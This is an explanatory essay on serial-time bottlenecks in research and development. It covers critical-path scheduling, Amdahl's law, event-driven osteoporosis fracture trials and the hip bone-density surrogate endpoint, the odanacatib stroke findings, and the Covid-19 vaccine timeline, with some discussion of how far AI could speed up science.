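# Serial-time bottlenecks in clinical trials, field testing and physical R&amp;D

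## What a serial-time bottleneck is

A serial-time bottleneck is a step in research or engineering that takes a fixed amount of calendar time and holds up whatever depends on it. Doctors testing a drug meant to prevent fractures have to follow patients until enough fractures have occurred. A wheat breeder has to wait for a crop to ripen before sowing its seed, and a metallurgist who wants to know how a steel will fare after decades in a boiler keeps samples hot and under load for years. Such steps occur in medicine, farming, energy, transport and chip manufacture, and they set a minimum time between an idea and a working product.

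Serial time is the calendar time a step takes because each part must wait for the one before it, however many people or machines work on it. A plant's hundredth day of growth builds on its ninety-ninth, so growing a hundred plants for one day each does not produce a ripe one. Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about running software projects, gives the best-known example, which is that bearing a child takes nine months, whatever the number of women. Reaping wheat is the opposite case, since twice as many reapers finish in half the time. A lot of work falls between these two cases. If n workers must all coordinate with one another, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three workers and 45 for ten. Past some point, communicating with a new recruit takes more of the team's time than the recruit's work saves.

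### Other reasons for waiting

A project can be delayed for reasons unrelated to serial time, the most familiar being queues and paperwork. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected figures on such delays in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*: ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and in one study peer review took 17 weeks. A reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round, so for most of those 17 weeks nobody is working on the manuscript. These delays vary with the institution's habits and sense of urgency. For Covid-19 treatments, the step from application to emergency authorisation took from 15 to 271 days, according to *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19*.

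Another cause of delay is a shortage of money or equipment. Blekhman estimates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Part of that time is also queueing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, cites particle accelerators with limited beam time and telescopes with limited observing schedules. Paying for a second telescope would shorten the queue for the first.

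Reluctance to adopt something that already works can also cause delay. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of time lags in health research, takes its title from a common estimate of how long research takes to reach medical practice. The studies behind such estimates use different start and end points, and reluctance accounts for only part of the total. Hebenstreit and colleagues questioned eight senior biomedical scientists, all of whom rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on how fast AI could speed up their field.

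The distinction matters because intelligence, staff and money shorten some of these delays much more than others. A capable assistant, human or machine, can draft an ethics application in minutes, extra reviewers can clear a backlog, and money can buy a second furnace. A hospital that distrusts a new treatment will need evidence and persuasion more than extra staff or money. But one of the eight scientists pointed out that when a study measures a treatment's effect three months after patients receive it, the three-month wait remains.

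Published durations usually combine serial time with other time. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a successful drug now takes about 10.5 years to go from its first human trial to approval. That consists of 2.3 years in phase I, which mainly checks safety; 3.6 in phase II; 3.3 in phase III, the large trials meant to prove that the drug works; and 1.3 in the regulatory process. Without the regulatory process, it would still take 9.2 years. Only part of those 9.2 years is serial time, because they also include finding hospitals, recruiting patients and deciding what to do next.

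### The critical path

Whether a wait delays a project also depends on what people can do in the meantime. Suppose a firm wants to sell pipes with a new coating against rust, and has to complete these jobs:

| Job | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the coating | 2 | – |
| Coat sample pipes | 1 | Choosing the coating |
| Leave the samples in salt water | 12 | Coating the samples |
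| Write up the test and obtain approval | 3 | The salt-water test |
| Build the production line | 8 | Choosing the coating |
| Train the operators | 2 | Building the line |
| Begin production | 1 | Approval and training |

The chain of jobs that includes the salt-water test takes 19 months and the chain that includes the factory work takes 13, so the firm needs 19 months. The longest chain of dependent steps is the critical path, and it sets the earliest date on which a project can finish. Building the line and training the operators share six months of slack, so doubling the building crew would not finish the project any sooner. If a chemist cut the salt-water test from 12 months to 4, the firm would save six months rather than eight, because the factory chain would then be the longer one.

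Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this idea into a method that the chemical company DuPont could run on an early computer. They treated a project as a set of events joined by jobs. If y(i, j) is the duration of the job leading from event i to event j, the earliest time at which event j can occur is

t(j) = the largest value of t(i) + y(i, j) over all jobs that lead into j, with t = 0 at the start.

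A job is critical when the time available for it equals its duration. Each job also has a "crash duration", the shortest time in which it can be done. Bricklaying may have a crash duration well below its normal duration, but the two are nearly the same for a test that leaves pipes in salt water, unless somebody changes the test. If every job takes only its crash duration, the longest path of dependent jobs gives the shortest time in which the project can finish, however much money is spent.

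DuPont tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and a 1% increase in variable direct cost saved another two months, because the money went only to jobs that were holding up the rest. In another case, the plan called for 27 mechanics but the site had 8. This shortage would have lengthened the critical path by about 20%, a delay that could be avoided by hiring more mechanics.

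### Amdahl's law

How much does a project gain when most of the work on its critical path gets faster and the waiting does not? Let f be the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and let the rest go s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

A ten-year programme with six years of unavoidable waiting has an f of 0.6. If all the other work goes 100 times faster, it shrinks from four years to about two weeks, but the programme still takes 6.04 years, which is only 1.66 times faster. Doing that work ten times faster would make the programme 1.56 times faster, and doing it infinitely fast would make it 1.67 times faster. After the hundredfold speedup, halving the wait to three years helps much more than speeding up the other work further. The programme then takes 3.04 years, which is 3.3 times faster than the original.

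The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967), which contains no equations, argued against machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for housekeeping, or data management, and this work seemed to be inherently sequential. Amdahl estimated that even with improvements to housekeeping, such machines could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort to increase parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

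A step that takes a small, fixed amount of time can take up most of a project once everything else is fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues imagined a 36-month biomedical project that included three months of biological waiting. If the thinking became 100 times faster and the remaining laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, and the waiting would grow from 8% of the total to 83%. Without the waiting, the overall speed-up would be sixtyfold instead of tenfold. These assumptions are generous, though, since seven of the eight scientists thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high.

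The formula depends on assumptions that may not hold. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the serial and parallel parts of a job as one of them. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the law to scientific progress and cautioned that the proportions may shift once intelligence passes some threshold. The law also assumes that the job's size is fixed, but with faster preparation a laboratory might put a thousand alloys in its furnaces instead of ten, wait just as long, and learn far more.

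The question has become pressing because s is now very large for work that can be done entirely on a computer. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had set about 4,000 open problems. In mathematics, the whole cycle of conjecture, proof and checking can run at machine speed. In most of science, a model may produce an answer in seconds, but the measurements needed to support it may take weeks. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes AI agents that handle ideas, planning, experimental design, analysis and writing, but not the experiment itself. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listing the speed of the physical world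 among the limits on what intelligence can do in biology.

### Five ways to shorten a wait

People can reduce f in five main ways. The simplest is parallelization, which means running steps or tests at the same time. The pipe firm does this when it builds its factory while the samples soak.

Engineers can also shorten a test through accelerated ageing, which uses severe conditions, usually heat, to produce years of wear in weeks or months. This works as long as those conditions speed up the damage that would have happened anyway and don't cause other kinds of damage.

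A third way is to measure something earlier. A clinical trial's endpoint is the outcome used to decide whether a treatment works, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement used in its place, such as bone density instead of fractures. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts what happens to patients. Simulation predicts the result before anyone runs the test. DeBardeleben notes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach a laboratory, although its accuracy depends on existing measurements.

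Finally, people can act before the result arrives and accept the risk. M72/AS01E is a candidate tuberculosis vaccine still in phase III trials. GSK, which developed it, has announced that the vaccine's backers have already settled who will manufacture it if the trial succeeds. In August 2026, South Africa's health department was preparing to introduce it, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Prepares for Potential New Adult TB Vaccine* (2026). These preparations remove some of the waiting that would follow a good result, though they don't shorten the trial itself. If the vaccine fails, some of the work will have been wasted.

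### The length of a test and the number of rounds

A learning cycle is one round of making a change, waiting for the result and using it to choose the next change. Five one-year tests in a row take as long as a single five-year test, but the ways to shorten them differ. A harsher test or an earlier measurement shortens each cycle, and better choices about what to test can reduce the number of cycles. Slow cycles add the most delay when a design needs many of them.

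Running every test at once would reduce the rounds to one, but no result could then guide the choice of a later test. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the trade-off for a designer who knows that one of N candidates is right and can recognise it by testing. With nine equally likely candidates and a test that lasts a year, testing all of them together takes one year and nine tests. Testing them one at a time takes five years and five tests on average. Parallel testing is therefore better when tests are slow, and sequential testing is better when they are expensive. Often the best plan is to test a batch of the most likely candidates and try another batch only if the first fails. The number of batches then grows roughly with the square root of N.

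Statisticians have found that a few rounds can be enough. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, much as a doctor might choose among treatments for a long line of patients. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) showed that a very small number of rounds, or batches, comes close to the best possible result. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) put the number needed for T patients on the order of log log T. With logarithms to base 2, going from a thousand patients to a million adds only one to this quantity. The result holds for a fixed set of options. An engineer who designs each new alloy based on how the last one cracked does not have that set in advance, and may need many more rounds.

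Extra intelligence could save the most waiting by reducing the number of tests needed, without making any single test faster. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a good enough reasoner can often skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. For drugs, Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, distinguishes a candidate's chance of success from the calendar time of its trial. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, so better candidates could spare companies many failures. But patients in the successful trial would still need as long as before to show whether the drug had helped them.

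## Osteoporosis drugs and the wait for fractures

Osteoporosis weakens bones until a minor fall can break them. It affects more than 10 million people in the United States, most of them women past menopause, and about a quarter of those who break a hip die within a year, according to the think tank IFP. A drug for the disease has to prevent fractures, so fractures are the natural endpoint for a trial. But few people with osteoporosis have one in any given year, so a phase III trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often runs for three to five years or more, and costs more than $500 million.

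### How many fractures a trial needs

Researchers can run such a study as an event-driven trial, which ends when a set number of outcomes has occurred rather than on a set date. If half the participants take the drug and half take a placebo, the number needed is

D = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)².

D is the number of participants, in both groups together, who must have a fracture. HR, the hazard ratio, is the fracture rate among treated people divided by the rate among untreated people, so a drug that prevents 30% of fractures has an HR of 0.7. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. The term z_a depends on the risk the designers accept of concluding that a drug with no effect raises or lowers the fracture rate, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk. The term z_b depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.28 for 90% power.

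The formula for D comes from the standard error of the estimated ln HR, which is about 2/√D with D fractures. For the trial to have its intended power, the true ln HR must be z_a + z_b standard errors from zero, and this condition can be solved for D.

For a 30% cut in fractures at 90% power, D is about 330. Suppose that 1% of untreated people have a fracture each year, and 0.7% of treated people. In a trial of 10,000, the untreated half supplies 50 fractures a year and the treated half 35. At 85 a year, the trial takes about four years. Other assumptions give very different waits:

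| Trial of 10,000 people | Fractures needed | Fractures per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% cut, 1% yearly risk without the drug | 330 | 85 | 3.9 |
| 50% cut, 1% yearly risk | 88 | 75 | 1.2 |
| 30% cut, 3% yearly risk | 330 | 255 | 1.3 |
| 20% cut, 0.7% yearly risk | 844 | 63 | 13.4 |

Hip fractures, the most dangerous kind, are rarer than the example assumes. In the main trial of Merck's drug odanacatib, about 0.5% of the women on placebo broke a hip each year. At that rate, even a trial with 16,000 people would take almost five years to confirm that a drug reduces hip fractures by 30%. By contrast, Covid-19 vaccine trials could finish within months because infections were common.

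Recruiting people at higher risk shortens the wait. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* lists placebo groups in which people without diabetes had about 18 to 60 fractures outside the spine per thousand people each year. But giving a placebo for years to people at high risk is hard to justify when effective drugs exist. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent trials have compared new drugs with existing ones for this reason. Such comparisons take longer. In the last row of the table, an existing drug has already lowered the risk to 0.7% and a new one prevents a fifth of the remaining fractures, so the trial takes more than 13 years. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard bone researcher, warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making newer ones harder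 to test.

### What more participants can shorten

The four-year example requires about 39,000 person-years of observation. Under the formula, 10,000 people could supply these in about four years, or 39,000 people in one. Enrolling more people therefore shortens this part of the wait. A trial of 20,000 people would take about two years, and a trial of 100,000 would collect its 330 fractures in under five months.

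Enrolling so many people also takes time. Merck needed 26 months to enrol 16,071 women in the odanacatib trial, at nearly 400 clinics in 40 countries. At that pace, enrolling 100,000 would take more than 13 years. But a sponsor could enrol people faster by paying for more clinics, so this limit is mostly one of money and organisation.

Adding participants to a trial does not make the drug act sooner. The formula assumes that the drug lowers the risk by the same proportion from the first day, but bone changes slowly. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) reports that bone density often keeps rising in the second year of treatment, though by less than in the first. If a drug took six months to strengthen bone, the five-month trial of 100,000 people would end before the two groups differed, and an effective drug would appear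 not to work.

Late side effects impose a similar limit, since a harm that begins in the third year of treatment can't appear in a one-year trial, however large. ARCH, a trial of the drug romosozumab in 4,093 women, could not end until the women had had at least 330 confirmed clinical fractures in total and all of them had completed a visit at 24 months. Enrolling more women would have produced the fractures sooner, but it would not have shortened the 24-month wait for the visit.

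### Odanacatib

Odanacatib passed its fracture test early but failed because of a harm that took years longer to confirm. The drug blocks cathepsin K, an enzyme that bone-dissolving cells use to digest bone protein. According to IFP, Merck's programme took 12 years and cost around $1.6 billion in today's money.

The main trial began in 2007 and was due to continue until 237 women had broken a hip, according to Merck (2012). By the formula, that number gives 90% power to detect a cut of about a third in hip fractures. When the count reached roughly 70% of the target, the data monitoring committee recommended stopping because the drug was working so well. In the final results, 65 women on odanacatib had broken a hip, against 125 on placebo. X-rays showed new spinal fractures in 3.7% of the women on the drug and 7.8% of those on placebo.

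The committee also noted unresolved safety issues. Merck planned to study them in a blinded extension, in which women could stay on the drug or placebo for up to five years in total. It had intended to apply for approval in the first half of 2013. It postponed the application to 2014 and then to 2015 to collect more long-term data, according to *Bone Loss Drug Passes Trial*. In September 2016, Merck (2016) announced it was abandoning odanacatib because an independent analysis had confirmed that the drug increased the risk of stroke.

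During the main trial, 136 women on odanacatib had a stroke, compared with 104 on placebo. By the end of the extension, the totals were 187 and 137, an increase in risk of about 37%. The formula for D applies to harms as well as benefits. A trial would need about 420 strokes to detect an increase of that size with 90% power, but there were 324 among the 16,000 women, who were followed for a median of four years.

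Only part of the delay was biological. The last woman joined the trial in November 2009, so the five-year limit ran out in November 2014. It then took nearly two years to check and analyse the results and for Merck to decide what to do.

*Beyond resorption-driven coupling*, a review of bone-cell biology, links the strokes to cathepsin K's role in remodelling blood vessel walls, since the drug blocked the enzyme there as well as in bone.

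### Why fluoride discredited bone density

Measuring bone density avoids the wait for fractures. Doctors have scanned bones routinely since the 1980s. A scan gives a result for every participant, whereas fewer than one in a hundred people in the four-year example had a fracture in any year. But density is a surrogate endpoint for fractures, and it was a very poor guide to fluoride's effect on them.

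Doctors had used fluoride to treat osteoporosis for over 30 years when Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, assessed it. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, describes the trial that did most to change opinion. For four years, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium and either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. The main results appeared in 1990. Compared with the placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. It also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 in the placebo group.

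The new bone was dense but weak because fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and turns hydroxyapatite, their normal material, into fluorapatite, which makes the tissue more brittle. A scan measures how much mineral is present but not how well the bone resists breaking. Fluoride also lowered density by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled the available trials and also found that fluoride made spines denser without reducing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increased fractures elsewhere.

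A second disappointment followed in 1991, when one group of patients taking the drug etidronate seemed to have more fractures in their third year. The investigators thought the increase was probably due to chance, and the drug reduced fractures overall. IFP argues that people would have dismissed the result as noise if fluoride had not already made them suspicious. From the mid-1990s, new osteoporosis drugs had to succeed in large fracture trials to win approval.

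### Twelve years to restore a surrogate

In 2013 Bouxsein and colleagues began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) to find out whether changes in bone density had predicted fractures in trials that companies had already run. They eventually collected data from about 15 companies, covering 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

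In 2024, Vilaca and colleagues analyzed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip bone density rose on the drug than on placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures. They then fitted a line through the trials, giving more weight to those with more precise results. r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction that differences in density account for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. They also calculated how large a gain in density a new drug would need for the line to predict fewer fractures even after allowing for uncertainty.

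| Type of fracture | r² at 12 months | r² at 18 months | r² at 24 months | Gain needed at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3.07% |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| All clinical fractures | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 2.04% |

Waiting longer improves the prediction, although most of the improvement comes by 18 months. Researchers often consider a surrogate strong if its r² is above 0.65, and density reaches that level at 24 months for spinal fractures and for clinical fractures overall. It falls well short for hip fractures, which IFP attributes to their rarity and the resulting uncertainty. The 24-month figures come from only 14 or 15 trials. For hip fractures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.65, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

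Fluoride increased bone density around the hip by several times the 3.07% in the table, so it would probably have passed a density test. In response to the concern that another drug could mislead researchers in the same way, IFP argues that fluoride was a special case because it altered the chemistry of bone, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break bone down or build it. Companies must also now show in animals that a drug's effect on density comes with stronger bone, and fluoride would have failed that test. This is a good defence, but it relies on the animal tests as well as on density. In their 2025 paper, Vilaca and colleagues found that drugs with different mechanisms fitted the same pattern, but 17 of the 22 trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, and there were too few of the others to analyse separately.

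SABRE involved almost no biological waiting, because patients had already taken the drugs, had their scans and had any fractures. Collecting and analysing the data still took until 2018. Some datasets had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the team had to track down their owners and negotiate legal terms. The only delay that depended on patients came from trials that were still running, because companies could not share interim results. The leaders did this work alongside their teaching, research and clinical duties, on a total budget of roughly $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of one large fracture trial. Dennis Black, one of the leaders, told IFP that hiring more people to handle the data would have sped up the work.

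The remaining seven years went on winning approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law had set up a programme that let the agency qualify a surrogate for a stated purpose, so that any company could then use it without arguing the case again. Applicants submit a letter of intent, a plan and a full package of evidence, which the FDA aims to review within three, six and ten months respectively, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. SABRE sent its letter in 2018 and its full package in August 2023. In March 2024 the FDA promised a decision by January 2025, but it did not give one until 19 December 2025. The applicants needed some of the seven years to prepare their submissions, and they were the first to take a surrogate all the way through the programme, but the last review still took more than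 twice its ten-month target.

### Osteoporosis trials after the decision

The new endpoint is the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with a low-dose X-ray scan. FDA (2025) accepts it in phase III trials for women past menopause who have osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. IFP estimates that such trials will need 500 to 1,000 patients, cost under $100 million and take less than 18 months. The time estimate is too short, because each patient must wait 24 months for the final scan and recruitment adds more time. The new endpoint therefore reduces the number of patients by a larger proportion than it reduces the length of the trial. Teslo reports that Dario Amodei has predicted one-year trials for drugs designed with AI, which is half the wait this endpoint requires.

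In July 2025, before the decision, Entera Bio became the first company to obtain the FDA's agreement that a single phase III trial with hip density as its main endpoint could support an application for approval, according to Reuters' *FDA Qualifies Total Hip BMD as Regulatory Endpoint* (2025). The company is developing a bone-building tablet called EB613. Academic researchers also use hip density to compare existing treatments. *3 months vs 12 months of romosozumab for postmenopausal osteoporosis (LIDA)* describes a 12-month trial in Boston that used it to judge whether a short course of romosozumab, followed by another drug, works as well as the standard year.

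Smaller trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. Odanacatib raised hip density by an average of 10.3%, according to The Hospitalist, so it would have easily passed a density trial. Its effect on fractures was also close to what the SABRE line predicts. But at the stroke rates in Merck's study, a two-year trial of 1,000 women would have recorded about ten strokes in all, far too few to reveal the danger. The FDA could ask companies to follow patients after approval, but those patients would be taking the drug before doctors knew whether it was safe.

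### How long waits steer investment

Long trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Osteoporosis drugs can be tested unusually well in animals, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. In AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*, Black said that the time and expense of fracture trials had made developing new drugs unfeasible for companies. Weak demand may also discourage companies, since fewer than 15% of patients receive treatment after a fracture.

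Cancer provides broader evidence. Trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take more time when patients already survive for years. One trial in advanced prostate cancer lasted 3 years, while one in early-stage prostate cancer lasted 18. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams used this difference to study the effect of delay. They divided cancers into 201 groups by type and stage, and compared each group's five-year survival rate with the number of trials open to its patients between 1973 and 2011. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, but only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

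Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints based on blood and bone-marrow measurements. At the same survival rate, these blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and among them longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Among cancers with very short survival, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials, which makes it less likely that they are just easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimated that shortening the wait by one year would increase research investment, measured by the number of trials rather than the money spent, by 7% to 23%.

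For every 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones by a further 4.4%, though funding information was missing for about half the trials. Public funders would also prefer quick results, other things being equal, so fewer long trials alone need not mean that companies neglect them. But companies have a particular reason to avoid delay, because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing and they usually file before trials begin. Managers may also be too impatient for profits, and the study could not separate the two causes. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

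Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of the longer waits. If survival in other cancers had improved as it did in blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

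## Covid-19 vaccines and treatments developed at emergency speed

A large vaccine trial is usually event-driven, like a fracture trial, but it counts cases of a disease instead of fractures. In 2020 the American company Moderna took 342 days to get from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to US emergency authorisation of its vaccine, including the time for such a trial. Money and organisation saved some of the usual time, and the trial was quick partly because so many people were catching the disease.

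Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273, contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike protein found on the virus's surface. Cells that take up the RNA make the protein, and the immune system responds with antibodies. Most of the dates below come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), given by Moderna's president, and from FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020).

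| Date in 2020 | Step | Effect on the usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's sequence | – |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's sequence | Skipped: laboratory tests of the design |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | Overlapped with animal tests |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose in phase I | Shortened: 63 days from design to first dose |
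| May and June | Moderna signs up firms to make and bottle the vaccine | Overlapped with trials |
| 29 May | Phase II begins | Overlapped with phase I |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | Overlapped with phases I and II |
| 7 November | Trial has recorded 95 cases of Covid-19 | Waited for: second dose, immunity, infections |
| 25 November | Median follow-up reaches nine weeks | Waited for: delayed side effects |
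| 18 December | FDA authorises the vaccine | Shortened: 18 days from application |

Getting from design to first dose in 63 days depended on years of earlier research. Moderna had worked on vaccines against other coronaviruses since 2015 and already knew that the spike protein made a good target. In the two years before the pandemic it had also made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials.

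### Who took the risks

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US vaccine programme, describes how six companies saved time. Every company that reached phase III started it before finishing phase I. Moderna enrolled its last phase II volunteers on 8 July, so they were not due a second dose until August, after phase III had begun. Faster decisions also saved time. One company took three weeks to review its phase II data and prepare for phase III, instead of the usual six months.

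At least half the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, knowing that it might give people more than they needed. Teslo points out that trials are used both to confirm that a treatment works and to learn more about it, and the company gave up some of that learning by skipping the dose search.

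Volunteers bore the medical risk of these overlaps, because thousands received a vaccine before researchers had full results from the smaller trials. However, all six companies first collected safety and antibody data from a small group.

The financial risk fell mostly on taxpayers. A US government agency committed up to $483 million to Moderna in April 2020 and up to $472 million more in July, though Moderna also raised money from investors. By the end of the year, the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines. Five of the six companies had started large-scale production by January 2021, but only two had an authorised vaccine, and the other companies' doses would have been worthless if their vaccines had failed.

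Thanks to this early start, Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, according to Hoge. But even with payment in advance, production took time to increase. Plants that could fill vials were scarce, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had previously arrived within a week. By the end of January 2021, Moderna and Pfizer had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

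### Waits that money could not remove

Participants in the trial received their second dose 28 days after the first. The trial counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second dose, to allow time for immunity to form, so no case could count until 42 days after the first dose. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that immune responses appear about ten days after the first dose but protection peaks only after the second. Adding volunteers would not have shortened any of these intervals.

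Moderna then had to wait for enough trial participants to get Covid-19. It planned its final analysis for 151 cases, with earlier analyses at 53 and 106. By the formula used for fracture trials, 151 cases are enough to show that a vaccine with 60% efficacy beats the FDA's minimum of 30%. At the first analysis, 5 cases had occurred in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.5%.

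This wait was short because the infection rate was high. Between 7 and 21 November, total cases in the placebo group of roughly 14,000 people rose by 95, from 90 to 185, a rate of about 18% a year. At that rate, a trial of this size collects 151 cases in about three weeks. If only 1% of unvaccinated people had fallen ill each year, similar to the fracture rate in the osteoporosis example, the trial would have needed about a year.

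The FDA also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to reach that point. When the agency published this guidance on 6 October, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that it made authorisation before the November presidential election unlikely. Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), justified the requirement in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* on the grounds that side effects plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks and that early protection might start to fade in the second month. Some members of the agency's advisory committee thought two months was too short, according to FDA (2020).

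The rule probably delayed Moderna by two weeks at most. Median follow-up was seven weeks when the trial reached 95 cases. Moderna applied on 30 November using those data and sent the longer follow-up a week later. The delay would have been longer if the infections had come sooner.

### Could approval have taken two months?

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote that mRNA vaccines took nine months to win approval but "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". Nine months matches the 277 days from Moderna's first human dose to its authorisation. Amodei gives no breakdown of the two months, but adding up the steps provides a rough test:

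| Stage | Days in 2020 | Faster, keeping two months' follow-up | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human dose to start of phase III | 133 | 42 | 0 |
| Enrolling half the participants | about 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Between doses | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| After the second dose | about 63 | 61 | 21 |
| Preparing data and review | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 277 | 179 | 67 |

The middle schedule allows phase I just enough time to give a few volunteers both doses and watch them for two weeks. The full schedule takes about six months, so authorisation would have come in September. The fastest schedule takes slightly more than two months, but only under extreme assumptions. Researchers would have to enrol all 30,000 participants on the first day and give half of them an untested vaccine, and people in the placebo group would have to catch Covid-19 at November's rate. The 21 days after the second dose consist of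 two weeks for immunity to form and one week to collect 53 cases.

This schedule would have weakened the evidence for efficacy only a little. Even 20 cases would have been persuasive if 19 had occurred in the placebo group, since a vaccine with 30% efficacy would produce a result that good in fewer than one in 2,000 trials. But there would have been only about six severe cases, compared with 30 in the final results. Estimates for older people would also have been very uncertain. Even with all 196 cases, the 95% confidence interval for efficacy in people aged 65 and over ran from 61% to 96%.

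The larger loss would have been in safety and in knowing how long protection lasted. Doctors would have had no small trial in which to spot a common, serious reaction before 15,000 people received the vaccine. They would have watched those people for three weeks after the second dose, half the period in which vaccine side effects usually begin. They could not have told whether protection lasted beyond the first antibodies. The FDA was also concerned that fading immunity might make a later infection worse.

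The extra weeks revealed no harm that would have changed the decision, and the final efficacy of 94.1% was almost the same as the first result. Two more months would not have revealed the rarest harms either. Moderna's vaccine caused about 2.5 severe allergic reactions per million doses, too few for a trial of 30,000 people to detect however long it ran. This supports Amodei's broader complaint that the process was too slow, but regulators could not have known in advance that the vaccine would turn out so well.

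Delay also caused deaths. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, argued for releasing vaccines months earlier because 10,000 people were dying of Covid-19 every day. Aaronson also raised the objection that a rushed vaccine might have deterred more people, when between 16% and 40% of Americans were already telling pollsters they would refuse one. Krause and Gruber similarly warned that cutting the follow-up could destroy the decision's scientific credibility.

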